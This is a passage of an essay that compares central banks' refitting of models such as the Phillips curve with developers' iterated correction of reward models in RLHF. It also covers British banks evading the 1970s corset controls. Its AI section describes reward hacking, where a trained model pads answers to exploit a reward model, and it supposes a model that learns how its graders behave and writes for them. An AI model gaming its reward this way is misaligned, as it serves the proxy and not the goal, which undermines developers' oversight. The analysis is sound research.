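# Re-estimating monetary policy as an analogy for correcting AI training objectives, and where it fails

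## The comparison between monetary policy and AI training

Central banks steer inflation and employment using statistical relationships, such as that between the money supply and prices. These relationships shift, partly because firms, workers and banks adapt to what the central bank does, so its economists re-estimate them and the bank adjusts its policy. AI developers face a similar problem. Nobody can fully specify what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers train their models to score well on a measurable stand-in, which becomes less reliable as the models get better at scoring. Developers then collect fresh data and revise the stand-in. Some of the largest developers expect that revising it often enough will be sufficient. Economists have debated a closely related expectation since the 1970s.

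The same terms apply to both cases. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The corrector, such as a central bank or an AI developer, revises the proxy or the model behind it. Responders are the firms, banks and traders, or the AI model in training, that change their behaviour in response. Refitting means re-estimating the model or proxy on data from after the responders have changed their behaviour.

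### How central banks correct

In monetary policy, economists estimate a relationship from past data, the central bank uses it to set policy, people respond, and economists re-estimate it from the new data.

In the early 1970s many central banks chose the money supply as their proxy. They thought they could manage it and hoped to control inflation through it. Statisticians define money in several ways, narrow and broad, and each country tended to pick the definition with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney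 in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart describes this remark, now known as Goodhart's law, as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

The American economist Robert Lucas gave the deeper analysis, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The equations in a forecasting model summarize people's decisions. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which in turn depend on policy. When the policy changes, the decisions change, and so do the equations that describe them. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still fail to predict the effects of another.

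Lucas's own example was the Phillips curve, the statistical relationship between inflation and unemployment or economic slack. In a simplified version, a producer sees the price of its goods rise but cannot tell at once whether those goods have become dearer than others, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. So producers respond partially to any rise they did not expect. Take some invented numbers. Output goes half a per cent above trend for every point of inflation beyond what producers expected, and for years everyone expects 2%. A statistician who compares output with inflation over those years will find:

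output gap (%) = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The equation fits the data, and it seems to promise that 6% inflation would hold output 2% above trend. The central bank tries this, and at first it works. Then producers come to expect 6%, and the same habits generate a different equation:

output gap (%) = 0.5 × inflation − 3

Now 6% inflation produces no gain. If the central bank re-estimates the relationship and tries again, it will need 10% inflation for the same gain, which will last only until producers catch up again. The slope can change as well as the constant. In Lucas's model, the response weakens as the general price level becomes more volatile, because producers learn that a price rise is probably just inflation. If general and relative price movements start with equal variance and the variance of the general movements then triples, the response halves.

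Forecasters already knew all this. They refitted their equations often and adjusted them whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Lucas granted that this worked well for the short term, but he called it "both false and misleading" to hope that behaviour changes slowly enough for a constantly adjusted model to stay roughly right for the next few quarters. Some responses are immediate. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people at once spend a larger share of what they have left, so a forecaster has no gradual drift to track. Even a slow shift does harm, which officials seldom consider when they make decisions. In the invented example, the harm is the 6% inflation that remains after output has returned to trend.

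Lucas preferred to predict how people would respond to a policy. If a central bank follows a rule that people understand, economists have some chance of estimating how behaviour depends on the rule and forecasting how that behaviour will change.

### How AI developers correct

The AI loop in its most common form goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe one round of it and then its repetition. First, people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

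P(A preferred to B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

If answer A leads by one point, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The AI system being trained, called the trained model, produces answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A training run is one continuous optimization of this kind against a given source of reward. People then judge the new answers, and the loop starts again.

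The process has to start again because the reward model learned from the answers of an earlier, weaker model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, explains that those answers mostly earned low rewards, so the reward model becomes less accurate in the high-scoring region that training pushes the model towards.

An AI model can gain reward from some of the reward model's wrong guesses. For example, if the people who compare answers slightly prefer longer ones, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Padding then becomes an exploit, a way to score well on the proxy without serving the goal. Reward hacking is an AI model's use of exploits to obtain reward. The model does not need to understand anything about its situation to do this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Training past the point where a higher proxy score means a better result is called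 overoptimization.

Households and firms respond to monetary policy because it affects their own purposes, and no one rewards them for keeping a statistical relationship such as the Phillips curve stable. In RLHF, by contrast, the proxy is also the incentive, and every update moves the trained model towards a higher score on it. A reward model is therefore under more direct pressure than a money-supply target was.

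### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People now use Goodhart's law to describe almost any disappointment with a measure, which obscures whether a measure can fail without anyone responding to it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, three of which don't require an intelligent agent to respond to the measure.

Regressional failure is a statistical effect. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the cases with the highest proxy also selects cases where the noise happened to be high. Where goal and noise vary equally, a case ten points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only five points above average on the goal. This affects every inexact measure, and it probably played some part in Goodhart's original episode. Central banks picked the definition of money with the best past record, and some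 of that record was luck. The more a definition's record owed to luck, the more its performance would be expected to decline afterwards, even if no bank or household changed its behaviour.

Extremal failure occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to extreme cases where its earlier relationship to the goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A reward model is in the same position when the answers it scores are far better than any in its training data.

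In causal failure, the corrector's own action changes the relationship. For example, if someone uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills and builds enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and make the map inaccurate.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Despite the name, the other agent doesn't have to be hostile. The producers in Lucas's example have nothing against the central bank, but they undo its plan by looking after their own business.

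A trained model is harder to classify. It comes close to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes, in which the corrector gives an agent an incentive tied to the measure and the agent's search for high values then leads to extremal failure. That fits a model that drifts into padding. A model that could work out how its graders behave, and write for them, would be closer to the cobra breeders. How much refitting helps depends on the type of failure. Refitting cannot remove noise, though it can keep the measure up to date. It is the natural remedy for extremal failure, because it supplies data from the region the search has reached. It works on the windmill problem once the building stops. If an agent adapts to each new measure, however, every refit also gives it a new target.

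### The case for continual correction

The hopeful argument is compatible with nearly all of this, because it requires only that the proxy be corrected faster than it fails. The proxy needs to be accurate just for the answers the trained model is producing now and the slightly different ones it will produce next. Suppose a reward model is accurate out to some distance from the answers people have judged, and each round of training moves the trained model less than that distance. If people then judge the new answers and the reward model is updated on their judgments, the accurate region moves too. After twenty rounds, the trained model may be far from where it began, in a region where the first reward model would have been useless, but training will never have relied on a proxy that had failed.

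Three large AI developers have published versions of this approach. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the team repeated the process about weekly and had paid crowdworkers compare answers from each new model. These comparisons covered many more high-quality answers than the earlier ones, and the crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on a fixed set of judgements. Bai and colleagues also worried that training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, which narrows the data for the next correction.

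*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared different intervals between corrections. The slowest version fitted one reward model after all the judgements had been collected, another refitted it every 25,600 judgements (400 batches of 64), and the fastest updated it after every batch. The team reports that periodic refitting beats fitting once, and that the advantage grows as the interval shrinks. Their full method, which also seeks out the comparisons most informative for the reward model, needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match what the fit-once version achieved with 200,000. This is strong support for frequent correction, with two qualifications. First, frequent updates were not enough on their own. Earlier methods that updated continually improved for a while and then collapsed, and the team had to add a small constant to the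 training signal to prevent this. Second, the human judges were simulated by a larger model, which also marked the results, so the goal stayed fixed and could be checked at any time.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how Meta ran the loop over 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each deployment, Meta gathered conversations and judgements, retrained the reward models and trained the next version. The paper compares this process to climbing a hill whose shape can only be sampled nearby, and assumes that the hill is "reasonably smooth". Each step must be large enough to make progress and small enough not to overfit. Meta also screened its comparison data for differences in length and in the number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward length or emojis. In week-long trials, seven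 of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. But engagement is itself a proxy, and the trials do not establish whether users were better off.

Lucas's objection applies to the assumption that the hill is smooth. The argument for continual correction requires responses to change in small steps, and the response to the temporary tax surcharge did not. The argument also requires the damage between corrections to be tolerable. Whether repeated refitting settles down also depends on how strongly responders react to each new version.

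Writers on machine learning often cite the monetary origins of these ideas, but mostly in passing. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, mention the failed monetary targets before turning to AI metrics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Goodhart to reward hacking and briefly mentions Lucas. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites both Goodhart and Lucas and builds the expected manipulation into the model in advance, an approach Lucas might have approved of. Goodhart has also returned to the subject. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, derive prediction rules that hold up when people alter their own data at a known cost. Their rules address responses by the people a model makes predictions about, which is a different problem from responses by a model in training.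 This literature hardly discusses what central banks learned from decades of refitting their models, as the Federal Reserve has done with its Phillips curve.

### Five questions to put to each case

Whether the monetary experience carries over depends on features that vary from case to case, within monetary policy as well as within AI.

1. How many responders are there, and how strategic are they? An economy has millions, most of whom give the central bank little thought, plus some banks and traders who study it for a living. A training run usually has one. It may be a product of blind trial and error, or a system able to reason about how its developers grade it.

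2. How often do the responders move for each correction? In the fit-once version of the DeepMind experiment, the trained model could go through some 3,000 updates against a reward model that never changed. In the fastest version it went through about two before the next refit. Lucas thought that people usually adapt slowly, with exceptions.

3. Does the corrector observe the final goal? Central banks that targeted money could also see inflation, with a delay, and so could find out that the target had let them down. An AI developer often has only more human judgements of the kind that trained the reward model, with the same blind spots.

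4. Can the corrector undo an error? Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can go back to an earlier one, whereas no central bank can restore last year's expectations. But an old copy does not reverse what a model has already done to its users or to other people's computers.

5. Can the corrector change the responder itself? A central bank can alter the incentives people face and the information they have, and must take their aims as given. A developer can retrain the model and remove a bad habit directly, which is the largest advantage AI correction has on paper. It comes with a risk that central banks do not run, because a wrong reward model shapes the habits of the very system it was supposed to measure.

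## The Federal Reserve's re-estimated Phillips curve, 1960 to 2025

In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a Phillips curve in American data and presented it as a menu of policy choices, in which lower unemployment came with higher inflation. They also warned that this tradeoff would change in the longer run, and it did. Over the next two decades inflation rose a lot, but average unemployment did not fall. Lucas used their method as an example of how not to choose policy, and academic economists soon dropped it. But the method "survived and prospered" at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, as the economist Thomas Sargent wrote in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999).

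In *The Conquest of American Inflation*, Sargent modelled the Fed as a policymaker that refits its Phillips curve every period and acts on the result. That book and its sequels make the Fed the best-documented case of correction by refitting. Much of the work is easy to rerun because QuantEcon, a teaching project that Sargent co-founded, publishes the models with their code.

QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* fits a straight line to inflation and unemployment in each of three periods. From 1960 to 1983, inflation rises by 0.43 points for each extra point of unemployment, the opposite of what a Phillips curve should show. The line is nearly flat from 1984 to 2007, with a slope of 0.13, and has the expected negative slope since 2008, at −0.40. A central bank that had fitted the curve once and kept it would have been wrong about the sign for decades at a time.

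### Constant-gain learning

The simplest thing to refit is an average. Suppose the Fed tracks average inflation and, after each quarter, moves its estimate part of the way towards the latest figure:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest figure − old estimate)

With a gain of 0.03, an estimate of 2% and a new figure of 6%, the estimate goes up to 2.12%. Ordinary averaging works the same way except that the gain shrinks. The hundredth observation moves the average by a hundredth of the surprise and the thousandth by a thousandth, so all observations count equally and the estimate settles down. Constant-gain learning keeps the gain at 0.03 for ever. The newest quarter always gets 3% of the weight, and every older quarter loses 3% of the weight it had. After k quarters an observation has 0.97^k of its original weight, and it is down to half when

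k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 22.8

That is about 23 quarters, or nearly six years. After ten years an observation has 30% of its original weight, and after twenty it has 9%. Discarding information in this way makes sense only if the corrector suspects that the relationship itself is drifting.

A Phillips curve takes more than one number. The version that QuantEcon uses for the Fed of the 2020s is

inflation = a + ρ × last quarter's inflation + κ × output gap + error

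Here ρ is the persistence of inflation, the share of a rise that is still there a quarter later, and κ is the slope, the effect of economic slack on inflation. After each quarter the Fed updates all three estimates at once:

θ_new = θ + γ R⁻¹ X (π − X′θ)

R_new = R + γ (XX′ − R)

θ is the list (a, ρ, κ), X is the list of data that these multiply (1, last quarter's inflation, the output gap), π is inflation and γ is the gain. The bracket in the first line is the forecast error. R is a running record of how much the data usually vary and how far they move together, and it divides the correction among the three estimates. If the output gap was far from normal and last quarter's inflation was not, most of the correction goes to the slope. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* traces this family of updates to a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951. The algorithms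 that train neural networks descend from the same method, and machine-learning researchers call the gain a learning rate.

### A wrong model that fits its data

Refitting can fail even with unlimited data. Sargent's own example needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that unemployment really behaves like this:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + noise

As in Lucas's example, only unexpected inflation has any effect. The public understands the government's rule and expects whatever inflation the government intends. The government doesn't know any of this. It leaves expectations out, and its fitted curve is

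unemployment = 10 − inflation

The government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally and wants to minimize the sum of their squares. On this curve the best choice is 5% inflation with 5% unemployment. (Economists call choosing the best policy against a fitted curve a Phelps problem, after Edmund Phelps.) The government's control is imperfect, so inflation varies around 5%. When inflation comes out half a point high, nobody expected the extra half point, and unemployment comes out about half a point low. A regression on these data gives a constant of 10 and a slope of −1, which is the curve the government started with.

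This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which a wrong model fits all the data produced by acting on it. The government's forecasts are right on average, but it wrongly believes that zero inflation, which it never tries, would mean 10% unemployment. Once people expected zero inflation, unemployment would be 5%. So the government accepts 5% inflation without getting lower unemployment in return, and more data will only make it more confident in its model. Machine-learning theorists study a similar concept, the stable point, which is a model that doesn't change when refitted because it is already the best fit to the data its use produces.

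### Escapes and the Volcker disinflation

Whether the government stays in this state depends on the gain. With ordinary least squares, where the gain shrinks, simulated inflation stays close to 5%, although QuantEcon also starts that simulation with the government holding much firmer beliefs, which helps keep it there. With a constant gain of 0.025, inflation begins near 5%, falls almost to zero, stays low for a long time, drifts back up and falls again. In QuantEcon's run of 1,000 periods, it averages 1.4% and is below 2% in 77% of periods. No large shock sets off these falls, which Sargent calls escapes.

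An escape starts when a run of chance observations makes the link between inflation and unemployment look weak. This can happen because a gain of 0.025 gives the government an effective memory of only about 40 periods. The government then sees less benefit from inflation and lowers it a little. Because the public expects the cut, unemployment stays where it was. These new observations weaken the estimated trade-off further, so the next cut is larger. The estimated effect of inflation on unemployment soon goes from −1 to about zero.

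But the government still has the wrong model. Once inflation is low and steady, most of its remaining movement is accidental, and accidental inflation does lower unemployment. The estimated trade-off slowly returns, and inflation rises again.

Paul Volcker became chair of the Fed in 1979 and brought inflation down within a few years, causing a deep recession. Sargent offers two accounts of how the Fed came to lower inflation. In one, economists discovered that the trade-off was temporary and eventually persuaded policymakers. In the other, policymakers kept using the method Lucas had criticized, and their refitted curve shifted so unfavourably that it led them to low inflation anyway. The second account is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on refitting, but Sargent hoped it was false. If refitting had led the Fed to Volcker's policy, it would eventually lead it back to high inflation,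 as under Arthur Burns, the chair for most of the 1970s.

How long an escape lasts depends on what the simulated government assumes about the way its curve drifts. Sargent and Noah Williams showed this in 2005, after Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung had simulated governments that escaped once and then kept inflation low, apparently for good. These simulations show that refitting alone could have produced the Volcker disinflation, but they can't establish that it did, partly because Sargent deliberately left out the oil shocks and other supply shocks of the period.

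### What policymakers misjudged before 1980

Two later studies fitted models of this kind to American data and reached different diagnoses. In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004) restored the shocks to the model. They estimated that the shocks of the 1970s distorted the Fed's refitted curve, so the Fed misperceived the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and inflation rose sharply. On their account, the Fed updated its beliefs continuously but took about a decade to correct them, and they had not changed enough to explain Volcker's policy until the early 1980s.

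Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (2006) traces the policy mistakes back to the mid-1960s, about fifteen years before Volcker. Primiceri estimates that policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment, below which inflation tends to climb, and how persistent inflation was. In the 1960s they therefore saw slack that did not exist and expected any inflation they caused to fade. When it did not fade, they overestimated how much unemployment it would take to bring inflation down, and they put off doing so.

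The two models also differ from Sargent's original in where refitting leads. In Sargent's book, the self-confirming equilibrium has high inflation and the Volcker years are a lucky departure from it, whereas in Primiceri's model the equilibrium has low inflation and the 1970s are the departure. If Primiceri is right, refitting eventually corrects the policymaker's mistake, though it may take a decade and a half of damage, but if Sargent's book is right, refitting keeps leading the policymaker back towards the mistake.

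It is hard to choose between them because these studies infer what the Fed believed instead of measuring it directly. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) explains that Sargent, Williams and Zha work backwards from the history of inflation to a set of beliefs that could account for it. Such models identify beliefs but not the true curve. A good fit is also weak evidence that anyone held those beliefs, since the researchers chose them for their fit.

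*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that perceived trade-offs matter. In its study of individual members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, members who shared an economic outlook still recommended different policies because they perceived different trade-offs. The committee's decision moved almost one for one with what the chair wanted. The corrector's belief was therefore largely the chair's, and a new chair could change it faster than new data could.

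A central bank may also fail to change its policy after it changes its beliefs. In a 2005 study of the same history, Timothy Cogley and Sargent simulated a central bank that used incoming data to update the probabilities of three rival Phillips curves. By the 1970s, the bank considered the natural-rate model, in which high inflation has no lasting benefit, by far the most likely. It still did not disinflate, because the other two models, though now unlikely, predicted terrible results if it did.

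### The slow response of 2021

American consumer price inflation was last at or below 2% in February 2021, and it reached 9.1% in June 2022. The Fed did not raise interest rates until March 2022, after a dozen monthly readings above 2%. In *Rationalizing Fed Interest Rate Decisions in the 2020s* (2025), Sargent and Williams ask whether a Fed that refitted its Phillips curve and acted sensibly on the result would have waited as long.

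They argue that it would, because three beliefs had drifted over the preceding decades:

- Inflation had become less persistent. If 90% of a rise in inflation survives each quarter, two thirds of it is left after a year. If half survives, only 6% is left, and there is little reason to react.
- The Phillips curve had become flatter. Slack seemed to have little effect on inflation, so bringing inflation down looked expensive.
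- The economy had more slack than it really did. Early estimates of the output gap from 2020 to 2023 were persistently lower than the revised ones.

In 2019, former Fed chair Janet Yellen said that the slope of the Phillips curve had diminished very significantly since the 1960s and that inflation had become much less persistent.

QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* replicates the exercise for persistence and slope, using revised data and a gain of 0.03 per quarter. Each quarter the simulated Fed refits the curve, assumes that its new estimates will hold for ever, and picks an interest rate to minimize the discounted sum, over all future quarters, of

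(inflation − 2)² + 0.2 × (output gap)² + 0.5 × (change in the interest rate)²

From 1991 to 2025 the recommended rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. Like the actual rate, it hardly moves during the 2021 inflation surge and rises only in 2022. A high correlation is to be expected, because the simulation starts each quarter from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalizes large changes. A rule that repeated the previous quarter's rate would also track the Fed closely.

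QuantEcon's counterfactual is more informative. It reruns the recommendations with beliefs fixed at their values of early 2000, when estimated persistence was higher and the estimated curve steeper. With those beliefs, the model Fed tightens at once in 2021, and its recommended rate goes well above 4% before the real Fed raises rates. Since the loss function and the data are the same in both runs, the whole difference comes from twenty years of refitting. However, the exercise takes actual inflation as given, so it can't show how much inflation earlier tightening would have prevented.

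Sargent and Williams also had to stop the simulated Fed from learning in 2020 and 2021 by setting the gain to zero, because the pandemic figures were extreme enough to destabilize the estimates. QuantEcon does the same. When updating resumes in 2022, estimated persistence jumps back towards one, just as the real Fed stopped calling inflation transitory. The match is partly due to the researchers' choice of when learning could resume. That choice is defensible, and real forecasters faced it too, but the refitting formula can't make it. Someone has to decide whether strange new data are noise to ignore or the first sign that the model has failed, and the 2021 data were a mix of the two.

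### How past success misled the estimates

From the mid-1980s the Fed responded firmly to inflation, so rises in inflation soon faded and its regressions showed low persistence. It also offset booms before they could raise prices much, so the regressions showed a flat curve. Similarly, if a good thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees all winter, someone who compares the fuel bill with the room temperature will find no relationship and might conclude that the heating did nothing. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), citing earlier work by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, makes the general point that a central bank that stabilizes inflation removes the variation needed to estimate the slope, so the curve looks flattest when policy is good.

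Sargent and Williams prove a version of this in a small model of the economy where the central bank raises interest rates in proportion to inflation. A stronger response always lowers the measured persistence of inflation, and under some further conditions it also flattens the measured slope of the Phillips curve. A Fed that keeps responding firmly is in a self-confirming equilibrium, where its estimates are correct while it keeps doing so but wrong about what will happen if it relaxes. Low measured persistence was one reason the Fed relaxed after 2020.

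The Lucas critique applies here again, because the estimated equation reflected the Fed's own conduct. Faster refitting doesn't solve this problem. With a gain of 0.03, the years before 1984 carried little more than 1% of the total weight by the end of 2019 (though the big swings of the 1970s count for more in a regression than quiet quarters do). A higher gain would have removed them sooner. A gain of 0.01 would have left them with about 24%, but a Fed using it would have been much slower to notice when inflation calmed down in the 1980s. Variation that the central bank has not already cancelled is more helpful. For example, one national interest rate can't offset a boom in a single region, so a slope can still show up in regional data when it doesn't in national data. Economists have used methods based on such variation, though each needs its own assumptions.

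Financial markets noticed the change in the Fed's conduct. Taeyoung Doh and Stephen Vasiljevic of the Kansas City Fed report that in 2017–19, markets expected interest rates to be 1.9 points higher for each extra point of inflation they expected. In 2020–22 the figure was only 1.1, and it rose again once the Fed had tightened policy. Doh and Vasiljevic link a weaker expected response to more persistent inflation, as Sargent and Williams's argument predicts, so the belief that inflation was short-lived helped to prolong it.

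### Rival explanations

Sargent and Williams acknowledge a very different reading, in which the source of the episode was fiscal. On the fiscal theory of inflation, the value of government debt depends on the taxes people expect will be raised to repay it. If the government hands out a lot of money and nobody expects matching taxes, people try to spend it, and prices rise until the debt has lost enough of its value. Cochrane, in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Interest Rates*, points out that the large monetary and fiscal expansion of the pandemic produced a temporary burst of inflation, while the money the Fed created to buy bonds in earlier years did not. On this view, monetary policy can only move inflation from one time to another unless fiscal policy also changes. The Fed's mistaken estimate of the slope would then matter much less, and "transitory" would have been closer to the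 truth than it came to seem.

The Fed may also have changed its aims. In Sargent and Williams's model the Fed's aims stay fixed, so any change in its behaviour has to come from a change in its beliefs. But in 2020 the Fed announced that it would target average inflation, which allows a period above 2% to make up for one below. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025), in *Did the Fed Do What It Said?*, estimate that the Fed did what it announced, reacting to current inflation before 2020 and afterwards reacting strongly to the average and not to the current figure. After a decade of mostly low inflation, this change alone would delay a response to rising inflation. Romer and Romer (2024) put more emphasis on two less prominent changes in the 2020 framework, a move away from acting pre-emptively and a greater weight on employment. Either would make the Fed wait longer, whatever it believed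 about the Phillips curve.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the path of interest rates isn't enough to distinguish between them. Drifting beliefs are a better explanation of why "transitory" seemed reasonable to so many well-informed people than of where the inflation came from. In *Inflation since the Pandemic*, the Fed economists Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) attribute the inflation to severe imbalances between supply and demand that arose from the pandemic and the policy response to it.

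### What made refitting workable

Despite the method's faults, the Fed could still see the resulting inflation. The government publishes consumer prices every month, and the series that QuantEcon uses is missing only October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped data collection. Inflation is also one of the outcomes the Fed ultimately cares about, so a bad Phillips curve could not keep the Fed from noticing a bad outcome for long. By early 2022 the Fed might still have been unsure how persistent inflation would be, but it could not doubt that inflation was far above 2%.

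The other inputs were worse, because statisticians revise the output gap for years and nobody observes the natural rate of unemployment, which is why policymakers could misjudge it for so long in Primiceri's account. The Fed also had time to change its mind, because people's long-run inflation expectations move slowly when they trust the central bank. Hajdini and colleagues find that long-run expectations stayed generally well anchored through the surge, even as short-run expectations rose. That probably kept inflation from going higher or lasting longer. By September 2026 inflation was down to 3.7%, though it had not been back to 2% since the surge began.

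The public was not trying to corrupt the estimates either. A shop that raised its prices because it expected inflation helped to shift the Phillips curve, but it had no reason to hide those prices from the government's price collectors.

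## Strategic responses to British monetary controls, 1973 to 1992

From December 1973, the British authorities penalized any bank whose deposits grew too fast, which gave banks a reason to change what the statisticians counted. The banks found ways to arrange loans that never showed up as deposits. Currency traders had an even stronger reason to act strategically in 1992, because Britain had promised to hold the pound above a fixed price in German marks and they would profit if it failed. Both groups responded strongly and strategically, which weakens the argument that economies are easier to correct than AI models because people respond to rules weakly and without strategy.

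### The penalty for growth

The Supplementary Special Deposits Scheme, nicknamed the corset, followed a lending boom. According to the Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% in 1973. Companies could draw on their overdrafts whenever they liked, at rates that banks were slow to change, and the banks funded this lending by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale markets. Those deposits count as broad money, which grew by 28%. Some of the growth was artificial, because when wholesale rates rose above overdraft rates, big companies borrowed on overdraft and put the money straight back on deposit at a profit.

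The corset made growth expensive. The Bank of England applied it to each bank separately, and only to sterling deposits that paid interest. The authorities used it three times, for longest between June 1978 and June 1980, when it worked like this:

1. The Bank of England took each bank's average interest-bearing deposits between November 1977 and April 1978 as the base.
2. It allowed 4% growth from that base by August–October 1978, and 1% a month afterwards.
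3. Every month it compared the bank's average over three months with the permitted level.
4. A bank above that level had to hand over part of the excess as a deposit that earned no interest. The part was 5% of any excess up to 3%, 25% of the slice between 3% and 5%, and 50% of everything beyond.

Take an invented bank with a permitted level of £1,000 million and actual deposits of £1,080 million. It owes 5% of £30 million, 25% of £20 million and 50% of £30 million, which makes £21.5 million. What matters for its next loan is the tier it has reached, because it can lend out only what the Bank of England does not freeze:

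break-even lending rate = deposit rate / (1 − share frozen)

If new deposits cost 14%, the bank must lend at 14.7% to break even in the lowest tier, 18.7% in the middle tier and 28% in the top tier. A bank slightly over its limit could carry on much as before, but one far over it would lose money on almost any ordinary loan.

### How lending left the banks' books

The best-known way round the corset used bills. A company that wanted to borrow issued a bill, which is a promise to pay a fixed sum on a set date. Its bank guaranteed the bill, and an investor outside the banking system bought it. The investor then held an asset about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. Because the bank had only guaranteed the debt, neither a loan nor a deposit appeared on its balance sheet. The bill was also left out of sterling M3, the measure of money for which the government had published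 targets since 1976. Sterling M3 consisted of notes and coin and UK residents' sterling deposits at UK banks.

Bills held outside the banks, which the markets called the bill leak, stood at £150 million in early 1978. They reached £710 million within a few months of the corset's return that June and nearly £2,700 million by mid-1980.

The rules also let a bank subtract certain loans to discount houses from its counted deposits. Discount houses were specialist dealers in short-term bills and were exempt from the corset. A bank could lend to a discount house, which used the money to buy bills from the bank. The bank's counted deposits then fell, although its customers owed as much as before. This worked until the discount houses reached a legal limit on their own size. Banks also prepared for the corset's return while it was off. Between July 1977 and June 1978, the deposits it had controlled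 grew by 21% while sterling M3 grew by 14%, probably in part because a bank with more deposits in the base period would have a higher limit later.

In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, so UK residents could keep sterling in banks abroad, where the corset did not apply. The governor of the Bank of England asked UK banks not to book business offshore to escape the corset, but nobody could ask the same of foreign banks. The measured shift offshore was around £0.6 billion, well under a quarter of the bill leak at its peak. But the authorities had no way to stop it growing, and the Bank of England gives this as a reason for ending the corset.

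Each time the corset was on, banks bid less aggressively for wholesale deposits, and borrowing in order to redeposit became less profitable. Its effect on lending is harder to measure because it was always introduced alongside other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. The small penalties are also hard to interpret. Only 22 banks were paying in February 1980, after twenty months, and few had paid anything in the scheme's first two periods. Banks may have paid little because they complied or because they found ways around the limits, but in 1976–77 the reason was weak demand for loans. Few banks came near their limits, and they left most of the loopholes unused.

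### The money stock after the corset

The corset lapsed in June 1980, and lending came back onto the banks' books. Sterling M3 grew by over 5% in the month to mid-July and by over 7% in three months. That was more than the authorities expected, and they struggled to tell how much of the growth was new money rather than old lending that they could now see again.

In November 1980 Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament that returning business might account for between 4 and 6 points of the 8% recorded growth in July and August, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. In July, a £3,000 million rise in private deposits accompanied the 5% jump. At that ratio, the fall in the bill leak from nearly £2,700 million to under £500 million would add roughly four points, which matches Lawson's lower figure. Anything above that would have to come through other channels,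 which nobody could measure well.

Money grew at a recorded annual rate of 23.4% over the seven months to September, and Lawson put the underlying rate at about 19% (Hansard, December 1980). The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1980) gives a similar figure, perhaps 20%, and describes it as well above target even after allowing for the corset. So evasion was not the main reason money growth missed its target. But it distorted the measure, hiding growth while the corset was on and exaggerating it afterwards, just when the government most needed to know whether its policy was working.

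### The bet against the pound

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system of linked currencies, in October 1990. Naef (2022) explains in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* that the aim was to subdue inflation at home. The exchange rate was a proxy for inflation, because British inflation could not stay far above Germany's for long if the pound kept its value against the mark. The central rate was 2.95 marks to the pound, and the authorities had to stop the pound falling below 2.7780. As the pound neared that floor, Chote's newspaper article *Bank has plenty of firepower to defend pound* described the reserves and interest-rate rises available to defend it.

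For eighteen months the proxy worked well enough. Inflation fell, and Britain cut interest rates from 15% to 10%. Then the costs of reunification led Germany to keep its rates high, while Britain, in recession, needed lower ones. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) says markets were unlikely to believe in a defensive rate rise because it so clearly conflicted with the needs of the economy. France was due to vote on the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for monetary union, on 20 September, and traders expected a rejection to bring a general change of exchange rates.

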